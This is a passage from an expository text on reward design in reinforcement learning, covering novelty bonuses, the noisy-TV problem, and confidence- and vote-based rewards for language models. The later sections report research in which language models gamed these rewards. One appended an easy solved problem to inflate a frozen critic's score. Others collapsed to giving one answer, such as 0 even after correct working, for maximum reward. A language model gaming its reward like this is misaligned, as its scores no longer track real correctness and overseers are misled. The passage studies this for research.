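The second weight in the table applies to a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. Going straight back into the empty square repeats an action from two steps ago, so it earns 0.989 × 1/2, or about 0.49. An action last taken 100 steps ago earns about 0.98. The difference is more than three times the reward for a meal, which is enough to make the agent leave the empty square and try the other corridors, even though the model's predictions about food are as bad as before. The small reward for eating is still necessary because without it the agent would have no reason to eat a worm it found.

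In most uses of reinforcement learning, exploration temporarily hurts performance, and the designer wants to phase it out. Here the worm keeps moving to places the agent can't see, so the agent has to explore for its whole life.

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use reward to specify what an agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. Singh and colleagues agree with this advice for rewards written by hand. Their results show that a reward can usefully include knowledge about how to reach a goal, but they found such rewards through extensive search. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties was useful, which suggests that a designer could easily guess wrong.

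### Compensating for an agent's limits

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) proposed, as a general explanation for these gains, that a well-chosen reward compensates for limits on what the agent can compute, remember or represent. An agent with no such limits, given fitness as its reward, would already maximize expected fitness, so no other reward could improve it.

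That much is true by definition, but the explanation also makes a testable prediction that the advantage of a special reward should disappear as the relevant limit is removed. Sorg and colleagues tested this for planning depth by making the worm visible and varying how many moves ahead the planner looked, from zero to nine. Looking eight moves ahead is enough to find a route to the worm from anywhere in the grid. At each depth, they searched for the best combination of the reward for eating and the bonus for actions not taken recently.

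The bonus could not improve results at a planning depth of zero, where the agent moved at random whatever its reward, or at a depth of eight or more, where the fitness-based reward was already optimal. At depths in between, it helped a lot, and in some cases a planner with the bonus did as well as one that looked two moves further ahead without it. With the fitness-based reward, a planner that looks three moves ahead moves at random when the worm is more than three moves away, because it finds no reward within that range. The bonus makes it search systematically until the worm is close enough.

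The choice of reward function also partly made up for limited memory. When the worm was hidden again, the fitness-based planner ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps on average, and the best reward function raised this to 0.0745 worms per step. Sorg and colleagues compared both with an agent that remembered which corridor ends it had visited since its last meal and used this in planning. That agent ate 0.1153 worms per step without any bonus, so the best reward function achieved about two-thirds of what adequate memory provided.

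These figures also show that a longer life doesn't help an agent limited by its memory. Lifetime matters only if the agent can eventually learn the right behaviour. Sorg tested such a case in a gridworld called Fish-or-Bait, where eating a worm is worth 0.04 and eating a fish is worth 1. To get a fish, the agent has to pick up a worm and carry it to the fish without eating it. A Q-learner needs about 12,000 steps to learn this, and considerably longer to make up for the reward it could have collected by eating worms.

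Sorg searched for the best reward function for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewarded eating worms and penalised eating fish, although a fish is worth 25 times as much to the designer. An agent with so little time does better if it never tries to fish. From 26,000 steps onwards, the best function rewarded eating fish and penalised eating worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait. Agents with the best fitness-based reward didn't switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

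Beyond 40,000 steps, the best reward function kept a roughly constant advantage of 450 in total fitness. That is 0.009 per step in a life of 50,000 steps, and it would be 0.00045 per step in a life of a million if the total stayed the same. In this example, the agent with the better reward still ends with more total fitness because it learned sooner, even though the difference per step becomes negligible in a long life.

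Even a short life is a handicap only for an agent that learns inefficiently. In principle, a Bayes-optimal learner, which keeps track of every environment it might be in and plans its exploration accordingly, would make the best use of whatever time it had. This usually takes far too much computation, so Sorg counts slow learning as another computational limit. Samuelson and Swinkels apply similar reasoning to people, many of whom remain afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless. People sometimes misidentify snakes, and someone who mistakes a dangerous snake for a harmless one may not live to correct the error, so a general fear of snakes can be useful.

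An agent's particular limit also suggests what kind of reward might help it. In another of Sorg's gridworlds, two adjoining squares are dark, and the agent can't tell which of them it is in. With the fitness-based reward, it repeatedly enters the dark area and comes out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. Sorg added a penalty for moves whose outcomes the model had recently predicted badly, and a small bonus for moves the agent had rarely tried. The agent then took the longer, lit route and ate 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138. The best policy that avoids the dark squares achieves 0.0903.

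The same reward function, with its weights unchanged, also raised the rate from 0.0335 to 0.0782 worms per step in a world where a fan blew the agent backwards in a way its model couldn't represent. This suggests that a reward designed around an agent's weakness may carry over to other environments that expose the same weakness, although two small gridworlds are limited evidence.

### What shaping can't fix

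Potential-based shaping doesn't help the planner that keeps checking the empty square. The shaping theorem applies to any Markov decision process, including the agent's mistaken model, which the planner solves completely at every step. Adding a fixed potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the planner keeps making the same choices. Singh and colleagues conclude that an agent like this needs a reward that changes which policy is best.

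Shaping is also a poor fit for the step condition in Boxes. For a Q-learner, it is equivalent to setting starting values, whose influence fades with experience. A shaping reward for handling boxes would have to keep its influence through 10,000 steps without food to be useful when the food arrived. In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward for an agent with a short life makes fishing a bad policy, but shaping would leave it as the best policy in the long run.

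However, shaping can compensate for shallow planning. If a planner looks only H moves ahead, the shaping sum leaves a term, γᴴΦ(s_H), that depends on where the plan ends and so can change the planner's choice.

Sorg points out that this has the same effect as scoring the positions at the end of a search, a standard technique in game-playing programs. If the model is correct and the potential equals the optimal values, even a planner that looks only one move ahead acts optimally, as in the forager example. So this case doesn't require a more general reward.

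Many practical planners add further errors because they sample a few possible futures instead of considering them all. Sorg tested one in small mazes with pits, where an action had a 20 per cent chance of sending the agent sideways. The planner sampled only two outcomes for each action. Even with the true optimal values as the potential, it did worse looking three moves ahead than looking one move ahead, because the deeper search added more sampling errors. A potential can correct only for where a plan ends, while a general reward can also discourage particular moves along the way, such as a step beside a pit whose danger the planner tends to misjudge.

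Sorg used a gradient method to tune both general and potential-based rewards, and the general rewards did better at every depth tested. Part of their advantage may come from flexibility, since they had a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state, while the potentials had one number per state.

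## Built-in critics that reward novelty or the model's own confidence

Singh and colleagues found the reward functions in their experiments through long searches, each for one kind of agent in one family of gridworlds. Most designers instead write a general rule, such as a reward for seeing something new, and hope it will help in whatever environment the agent meets. The planner's bonus for actions not taken recently follows such a rule, although Singh and colleagues still searched for its weight.

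These critics compute reward from the agent's own experience. The reward might depend on how often the agent has visited a place, how badly it predicted what it saw there or, for a language model, how confident it was in its answer. The calculation doesn't include fitness, so the reward helps only where novelty or confidence happens to correlate with fitness.

### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus is

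r⁺ = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, including the current visit, and β sets the size of the bonus. The agent learns from the sum of this bonus and the task reward. If β is 0.2, the forager earns 0.2 on its first visit to a square, 0.1 on its fourth and 0.02 on its hundredth.

The bonus uses a square root because the typical error in an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus therefore roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a state. In 2008 Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, an agent that plans with a bonus of this form for each state and action acts nearly optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps.

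Counting breaks down when states hardly ever repeat. Two frames of a video game may differ by a few pixels, and a plain count would treat both as new. In 2016 Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability based on the images it has seen. If the model gives an image probability ρ before training on it once more and ρ′ afterwards, the estimated count is

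N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the density model just counts exact matches, and it has seen an image twice in 100 frames. Then ρ is 2/100, ρ′ is 3/101, and the formula gives exactly 2. A model that generalises also raises the probability of similar images, so a frame that differs by a few pixels no longer counts as new.

### Prediction error and random networks

Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 that an agent could learn to predict what it would see next and receive a reward for its errors. A large error suggests that the agent doesn't yet understand that part of its world. Pathak and colleagues adapted the idea to video games and other image-based environments in 2017, with the bonus

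r⁺ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a short list of numbers, called features, that a neural network extracts from the next image. φ̂(s′) is the agent's prediction of those features, and η scales the bonus. Suppose η is 1, the features are (1.0, 0.0), and the agent predicted (0.6, 0.3). The bonus is (0.16 + 0.09)/2, or 0.125. If training halves both errors before the agent makes the same move again, the next bonus is about 0.03.

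An agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels would earn reward by watching leaves blow in the wind. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the feature network on a separate task, inferring the agent's action from two successive images. The leaves' motion doesn't help with that task, so the features tend to leave it out.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses a critic made of two networks instead of predicting the future. The target network has random weights that never change. The second network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's outputs, and its squared error is the bonus. If the target gives 0.8 for an image and the second network gives 0.2, the bonus is 0.36. Once training has moved the second output to 0.5, the bonus falls to 0.09. The error stays high for images unlike any the second network has trained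 on, so it measures novelty much as a visit count does.

Burda and colleagues tested the bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long series of precise moves before scoring. To their knowledge, theirs was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's underlying state. It occasionally completed the first level.

Other systems have since passed that result. In 2020 Agent57, which combined a random-network bonus with a bonus for novelty within the current attempt, beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Go-Explore scored far higher on *Montezuma's Revenge* by storing promising states and returning to them before exploring further. Much of the difficulty had been returning to the edge of what the agent had explored, and a bonus that fades with each visit does not help with that.

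Researchers now use the game mainly to study other things. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) studies how agents lose old skills and includes a random-network bonus as a standard component. Forbes and colleagues tested their correction to curiosity bonuses on the game. Exploration in noisy environments is harder to call solved.

### The noisy television

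Suppose someone puts a television in one of the forager's squares, and at each step its screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 every time. A forager rewarded for prediction error can collect 0.25 per step forever by staying there. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 2.5, while the walk to the food is worth 0.729, so a forager that learns perfectly will stay at the television.

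Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, though dice, faulty sensors and crowds can cause it too. A bonus based on how often the agent has visited each square doesn't depend on what the screen shows, so it fades at the television's square as it does anywhere else. A bonus based on how often the agent has seen each whole image also fades if the screen is only ever black or white. But a screen full of random static almost never shows the same image twice, so the image-based bonus stays near its maximum.

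Random network distillation works on the black-and-white screen because the target network's output depends only on the current image. The second network can learn the right output for both images without having to predict which comes next. Static is harder because it keeps producing new images.

Pathak and colleagues' features leave out a television that the agent can't affect. But if the agent has a remote control, a change of picture reveals that it pressed the button, so the features have to include the screen. In a 2018 study, Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a television that the agent could control in a simulated maze, and it greatly slowed their curious agent's progress towards the goal.

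### Learning progress

Schmidhuber recognised the problem in 1991 and suggested rewarding the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for their errors:

r⁺ = e_old − e_new

Here e_old is the prediction error before some recent training and e_new is the error afterwards, both measured on the same kind of experience. The black-and-white television offers nothing to learn, so the error stays at 0.25, the bonus is 0, and the forager loses interest. Suppose the forager then finds a door that always opens when pushed (an outcome coded as 1), but at first predicts 0.5. If training moves the prediction to 0.6, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and the forager earns 0.09. By the time training moves the prediction from 0.90 to 0.92, the reward is less than 0.004, so the forager loses interest in the door as it learns how the door works.

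*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) builds an exploration method called Learning Progress Monitoring on this principle and cites evidence that people also track their learning progress when they explore. It still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem, more than thirty years after Schmidhuber's proposal.

One reason is that progress is hard to measure, because the critic has to detect a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose the television shows a random brightness between 0 and 1. The best prediction is again 0.5, but the squared error varies from frame to frame, with an average of about 0.083 and a standard deviation of about 0.075. If the critic compares the average of ten old errors with the average of ten new ones, chance alone will often produce a difference of 0.03. Reducing that to 0.005, so that a real improvement of 0.01 would stand out, requires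 about 440 frames in each average, and an agent might master a simple door long before it has seen that many.

The critic can reduce the noise by keeping an old copy of the predictor and testing the old and current versions on the same frames. This takes more memory and computation, and the designer still has to choose the copy's age. The critic also needs separate estimates for different parts of the world, because in a single estimate, improvement in one room can hide a lack of it in another.

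If a skill takes a thousand attempts to show any improvement, a critic that rewards learning progress can't distinguish it from noise before then. The agent can also exploit a critic that rewards every fall in error but doesn't penalise rises. It can repeatedly earn reward for relearning things its predictor has forgotten, much as the bicycle rider earned reward for circling.

### Rewarding a language model for being sure

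Critics for language models often reward confidence, the opposite of surprise. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to all the tokens in its vocabulary at each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model writes a solution and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches an answer key. Producing the key is expensive and may be impossible for problems that no person can solve. Since 2025, several groups have tried replacing the key with a measure of the model's own confidence.

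A critic that rewards the model's own confidence is not fully separate from the agent, because it computes the reward from probabilities that training changes. The model can therefore raise its reward just by becoming more confident.

Confidence rewards rely on the fact that models are often less sure of their wrong answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions for such a reward to be informative. The starting model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand.

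Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty. At each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from uniform, and then it averages over the response. For a vocabulary V and model probabilities p(j), the value at one token is

−(1/|V|) Σⱼ ln( |V| · p(j) )

Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is −Σⱼ p(j) ln p(j). With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two measures give:

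| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

Entropy can't fall below 0, but self-certainty keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become less likely.

Zhao and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B (1.5 and 3 billion parameters), on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each update used 128 problems with seven solutions each. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem and makes the better-than-average solutions more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the starting model.

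For the 3B model, they compared self-certainty with two other rewards, one for matching an answer key and one for matching the model's own most common answer. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, MATH500 consists of competition problems, and the last two columns are programming tests. Scores are percentages.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
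| None (starting model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, the model trained on self-certainty scored within a few points of the model trained with the answer key. It scored higher in programming, although the training contained no programming problems. Most of the gain in mathematics came in the first ten updates, after which the self-certainty model scored 81.1 on GSM8K and 61.8 on MATH, slightly above its final scores.

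Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used entropy instead. Their reward is the negative of a response's average token entropy, so a token with the probabilities in the table's last row contributes −0.17 and one with uniform probabilities contributes −1.39. They point out that exploration methods mostly try to raise entropy, while theirs lowers it. They tested six models that had already been trained to follow instructions. Except on GSM8K, they trained each model on the test questions, without the answers.

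They also ran several rival methods on one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The averages below cover five benchmarks, including AIME 2024, which has 30 questions from a difficult American school competition.

| Reward | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.2 | 11.0 |
| Correct answer format only | 52.8 | 15.6 |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 52.8 | 15.6 |
| Self-certainty | 55.5 | 20.0 |
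| Most common answer | 55.9 | 17.2 |
| Low entropy | 57.7 | 27.0 |

About a third of the gain from rewarding low entropy also appears with a random reward or one that only checks the answer's format. The rest seems to depend on the model's confidence. The low-entropy reward leads the majority-vote reward only because of AIME, where ten percentage points is about three questions, and the two are practically tied when AIME is excluded.

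*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal et al., 2025) also reports large gains from an entropy reward, but Zhao and colleagues found that entropy minimisation made their models collapse. The results may not conflict, since Zhao and colleagues started from base models, while Prabhudesai and colleagues used instruction-tuned models and mostly small sets of questions.

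### Rewarding agreement with the majority

A critic can also use majority voting instead of probabilities. It samples many responses to a question, treats the most common final answer as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that agrees and 0 to the rest. Suppose five of eight responses give 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The five that gave 12 get a reward of 1. After GRPO subtracts the average of 0.625 and divides by the standard deviation, those five score about +0.77 each and the other three about −1.29. If the correct answer is 15, the update makes both correct responses less likely.

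In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this reward to the test questions themselves, without their answers. They sampled 64 responses per question for the vote and used 32 of them for training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1 to 27.7. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 4.6 to 10.0 on AIME, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8 to 0.

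Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the same majority-vote reward to train for longer on large sets of problems, and tested the model on separate competition questions. With two of the three training sets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B matched the peak accuracy it reached when trained with an answer key. With all three, its peak accuracy using the vote was roughly double its starting accuracy.

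### From early gains to collapse

The third training set was DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy on it peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while accuracy kept improving in training with the answer key. The majority-vote reward jumped when accuracy fell. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. They saw a similar collapse on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the data.

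A model that always gives the same answer earns the maximum reward because its answers always agree with each other. Solving every problem earns the same reward but is much harder to learn.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a model that could still do the calculations after its answers had collapsed. After 846 updates with the majority-vote reward, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 both to a question about preparing a sugar solution and to one about the top speed of a wheel. Its working contained the correct result each time (68.4 grams of sugar in the first case), but it then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

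In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether better settings could prevent this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five different confidence and voting rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of responses and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Results eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports a sharp decline with majority voting on all three models it tested.

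The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a hundred-token response scores 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. The entropy rewards average over tokens, which encourages padding, and models trained on them began to repeat themselves. Ten tokens with an entropy of 1 give a reward of −1, but adding 90 repeated tokens with almost no entropy raises it to about −0.1. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest.

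Keeping the critic fixed doesn't necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to append an extra, already solved problem to its answer. The frozen copy gave this easy addition a high self-certainty score, which raised the average, and accuracy collapsed. They saw no such exploitation when the critic changed along with the model.

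Shafayat and colleagues found the reverse for voting. When the starting model voted once on every problem and those votes stayed fixed, training was much more stable and did about as well as with fresh votes. This is probably because a fixed vote accepts only one answer per problem, so giving the same answer to everything no longer earns a high reward. A frozen copy computing self-certainty will score any text, including text added only to raise the score.

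### Why more problems can make it worse

He and colleagues show how voting sharpens the answer to a single question. If p is the probability of the most common answer, and the model trains all the way to the best policy for that reward, the new probability is

p′ = p e^(1/β) / ( p e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. If β is 1 and p starts at 0.40, repeated rounds give 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97. (In practice β is far smaller, but each update goes only part of the way.) As long as the most common answer stays the same, its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

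This explains why a model becomes sure of its wrong answers, but not why it ends up giving the same answer to everything. He and colleagues found a clue when they varied the number of training problems while keeping the number of updates at 600. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but consistently collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simplified model in which every question has two possible answers, A and B. If the model gives an answer with probability p and votes with three samples, the average push towards that answer is

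F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is 0 at p = 0.5, rises to about 0.096 at p = 0.79, and then shrinks again.

Suppose the model leans towards A on half the questions and towards B on the other half, each with probability 0.6. The pushes cancel out. If the model then develops a slight general preference for A by chance, its lean rises to 0.62 on the first half and falls to 0.58 on the second. The push towards A becomes 0.057 and the push towards B becomes 0.039, so the general preference grows, which widens the difference further. If the leans had been 0.91 and 0.89 instead, the pushes would have been 0.067 towards A and 0.076 towards B, and the general preference would have weakened.

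Training therefore becomes a race. Each question gradually becomes surer of its own answer and eventually leaves the range in which the general preference can grow. With N questions, each gets only 1/N of the training, so this takes longer. The general preference gets a contribution from every question at every stage, and more questions give it more time to take over. In Ding's simulations, collapse set in at about

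λ² N ln( 0.096 / F ) = 2.6

where F is the push at the starting probability and λ is how strongly the shared preference affects each question. If λ is 0.2 and the questions start at p = 0.6, the critical number is about 93. If they start at 0.7, it is about 480, and above 0.79 this simple model never collapses.

Ding also trained a small neural network with the voting reward. Removing the shared preference from its design prevented collapse, and putting it back caused collapse again, which is good evidence for the mechanism. Predictions of whether a particular network would collapse ranked runs by risk, but they were right no more often than a rule that always predicted collapse.

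The critical number also depends on the type of question. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on only 64 questions with ten lettered options each, mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. A preference for one letter directly affects the answer to every such question, so λ may be especially large for questions of this type.

Training on a small set of questions can also be stable for a simpler reason. Once all the responses to a question agree, each gets the average reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is why they saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. On a large set, training keeps reaching new questions on which the responses still disagree, so GRPO still has something to reinforce.

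### Preventing the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy on several tests peaked at about the same point in training, and that holding back 1 per cent of DAPO with its answers was enough to find that point. They also tried a method that needed no answers, training only on the third of the problems where the votes agreed most. This delayed the collapse and kept accuracy improving over three passes.

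A bonus for varied answers can also help, but in the experiment with lettered options, a bonus that kept a fresh model from collapsing could be too small to rescue one that had already collapsed. Ding derived a bonus that rewards a model for spreading its answers evenly across the whole batch. In the small network, this bonus stopped the answers from all becoming the same, but another shared pattern then became dominant and accuracy still suffered.

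Other methods try to improve the votes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds safeguards that raised the average on the strongest of its three models from 57.6 to 59.7 per cent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool before the vote, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 45.9 to 48.8. The benefit was largest on the hardest problems, where the majority is most often wrong.

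He and colleagues had models check their own answers to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The checks became less accurate around update 200, as the model began to exploit them, and then recovered, while the true score kept rising. An instruction-tuned model's score rose from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. Greater confidence doesn't make the arithmetic easier to satisfy, but few tasks are this easy to check.

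The timing of collapse can also help predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with an answer key. He and colleagues trained seven models with the voting reward and recorded when the reward's accuracy fell below 1 per cent. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training. The researchers say the test needs no answer key, but they define the reward's accuracy by comparison with correct answers, so it isn't clear how one would run the test without them.

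### New ability or sharpening

Researchers disagree about why accuracy rises. The model may be learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or training may be making it reliably give good answers that it previously gave only some of the time.

Zuo and colleagues present the main evidence for new ability. On a set of American school competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on its own votes, became more accurate than the votes it started with, which one would expect to be the upper limit. The accuracy of its votes rose along with that of its single answers. Models trained on one benchmark also improved on others. Zhao and colleagues' gains in programming also suggest new ability.

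However, the starting vote only weakly limits what the model can learn. Suppose the correct answer appears in 5 of 64 samples and a wrong one in 20. The correct answer loses the vote, but the model can already produce it, and training on related questions might make it the most common answer. He and colleagues saw something like this when they trained a model on six single problems for which the reward mostly favoured a wrong answer. The model then solved two other problems it had been getting wrong. They also trained on 32 problems where nearly all the votes were wrong, and accuracy on separate competition questions still improved. The model can't have learned the correct answers to those 32 problems from the reward, so it must have learned something more general, such as working more carefully or finishing in the required format.

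Other results support the sharpening explanation more directly. He and colleagues used an entropy reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems. Its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer. Agarwal et al. found that lowering entropy while a model is answering, without changing its parameters, can also improve results. They conclude that the method brings out abilities the model already had.

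The starting scores also suggest that much of the gain came from learning to present answers properly. In the tool-verification experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B initially solved 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3 per cent of those of medium difficulty, whereas a model limited by its mathematical ability should do better on the easy ones. After training with the voting reward, it solved 95 per cent of the easiest problems and 47 per cent of the hardest. The 1.5B model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments initially produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat-style prompts and scored 0.2 per cent on GSM8K. After training, it scored 71.1 per cent.

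Supporters of sharpening disagree about what determines whether it helps. *No Free Lunch* (2025) attributes the early gains to correcting underconfidence and the later decline to overconfidence, and finds that results depend on the model's starting entropy. He and colleagues doubt that entropy is the cause, because in both model families they compared, the base models started with more entropy than their further-trained versions but collapsed sooner. They think the outcome depends on whether the model's confidence matches correctness on each question. Consistent with this view, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that voting rewards recover some solutions but make the model worse on other questions by repeatedly reinforcing a wrong majority.

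A stricter test would sample the starting model hundreds of times on each problem and check whether training produces correct answers that never appeared in those samples. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning produced such answers on some logic tasks. But that training used verified answers, which gave the model new information. A confidence reward is based only on the model's own predictions, so sharpening is the better explanation of its gains until a similar result appears without verified answers.

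## Critics inherited through evolution

Unlike the novelty and confidence rewards, which researchers wrote, animals' critics evolved without anyone writing a rule or scoring the results. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether simulated agents could also learn with natural selection as the only feedback. In their method, evolutionary reinforcement learning, each agent inherits its own critic.

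### Two networks in one genome

Each agent has two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes what the agent senses and outputs a single score for how good its situation is. The action network takes the same inputs and outputs a move. The genome contains the evaluation network's weights, which stay fixed for life, and the action network's starting weights, which change as the agent learns.

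An agent's life repeats the same few steps:

1. The evaluation network scores the current situation.
2. The agent subtracts the previous score, and the difference is the reward for its last move.
3. If the score rose, the agent adjusts its action network to make that move more likely in that situation. If it fell, the agent makes the move less likely. It may rehearse the lesson up to 20 times.
4. The action network chooses the next move.

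An agent that gathers enough energy can reproduce, and one that runs out of energy or health dies. Offspring inherit a mutated copy of the genome their parent started with, but nothing the parent learned. Genes become more common because their carriers leave more descendants. Ackley and Littman didn't set birth or death rates or compute a fitness score.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and published their code, because the original paper omitted many settings, including the learning rates. The world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. An agent sees up to four squares in each of four directions and senses its own health and energy. In the rebuilt version, a move uses 0.3 units of energy out of a maximum of 100, and a plant restores up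 to 100. A carnivore's attack or a collision with a wall removes a tenth of full health. Climbing a tree hides the agent from carnivores.

The rebuilt version codes a plant three squares away as 0.67, one two squares away as 0.83 and an adjacent one as 1. Suppose an agent's evaluation network gives this input a weight of 2. Each step towards the plant raises the score, so the agent learns to approach. But when the agent eats the plant, it disappears and the score drops by 2. If the agent senses its energy on a scale from 0 to 1 and the meal raises it from 0.4 to 1, the weight on energy must be above 3.3 for the meal to raise the score overall. With a smaller weight, the agent learns to walk up to plants but not eat them.

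Unlike an adaptive critic, the evaluation network can't learn the value of being near food from experience. Evolution has to supply that value, because the agent's reward is only the change in the network's score from one moment to the next. These rewards sum to zero around a closed loop, as in potential-based shaping without discounting. However, the learning rule uses only whether the score rose or fell, so a loop with three small rises and one large fall counts as three successes and one failure.

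### Learning and evolution, together and apart

Ackley and Littman compared their full method, which combines learning and evolution, with agents that only learned and agents that only evolved. Their controls were agents with fixed random weights and agents that moved at random. Populations that both learned and evolved survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one, and those that only learned outlasted those that only evolved.

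Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo criticise the original for giving no confidence intervals or statistical tests. They ran each version 4,000 times, stopping when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps:

| Agents | Average survival (steps) | Populations alive at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
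| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

The full method again came first and learning alone second, but evolution added only about 6 per cent to the average survival of learning agents. Evolution alone did worse than random movement. Selection has little time to improve anything in a run of 2,000 steps, but this doesn't explain why evolving agents died out sooner than agents with fixed random weights.

Learning alone helps even though, without inheritance, the agents learn from random evaluation networks. This is possibly because a run lasts until the last agent dies, so a few agents whose random goals happen to favour plants can keep it going. Agents with harmful goals may die only a little sooner than they would have anyway.

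Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules. These agents survived for 1,277 steps on average with learning and evolution, and for 1,149 with learning alone, which beats the neural agents that had both. In runs this short, the form of the agent mattered more than whether it evolved. (ChatGPT wrote the first drafts of the paper, which is a preprint, but anyone can check the code.)

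### From learned to inborn behaviour

Ackley and Littman also kept one well-adapted population running for more than three million steps, far beyond the original time limit. Early agents had to learn that plants were worth approaching, but over the generations approaching plants became inborn.

This is an example of the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who argued in 1896 that learning can steer evolution even though parents don't pass on what they learn. Suppose an agent survives only if all ten of its switches are set correctly. A genome that fixes all ten at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, and selection can't favour genomes that come close. Now suppose agents can guess the settings they don't inherit. An agent that inherits five correct settings needs 32 guesses on average to find the other five, and one that inherits six needs only 16. Each correct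 inherited setting saves time, so selection favours it, and eventually agents have little left to learn.

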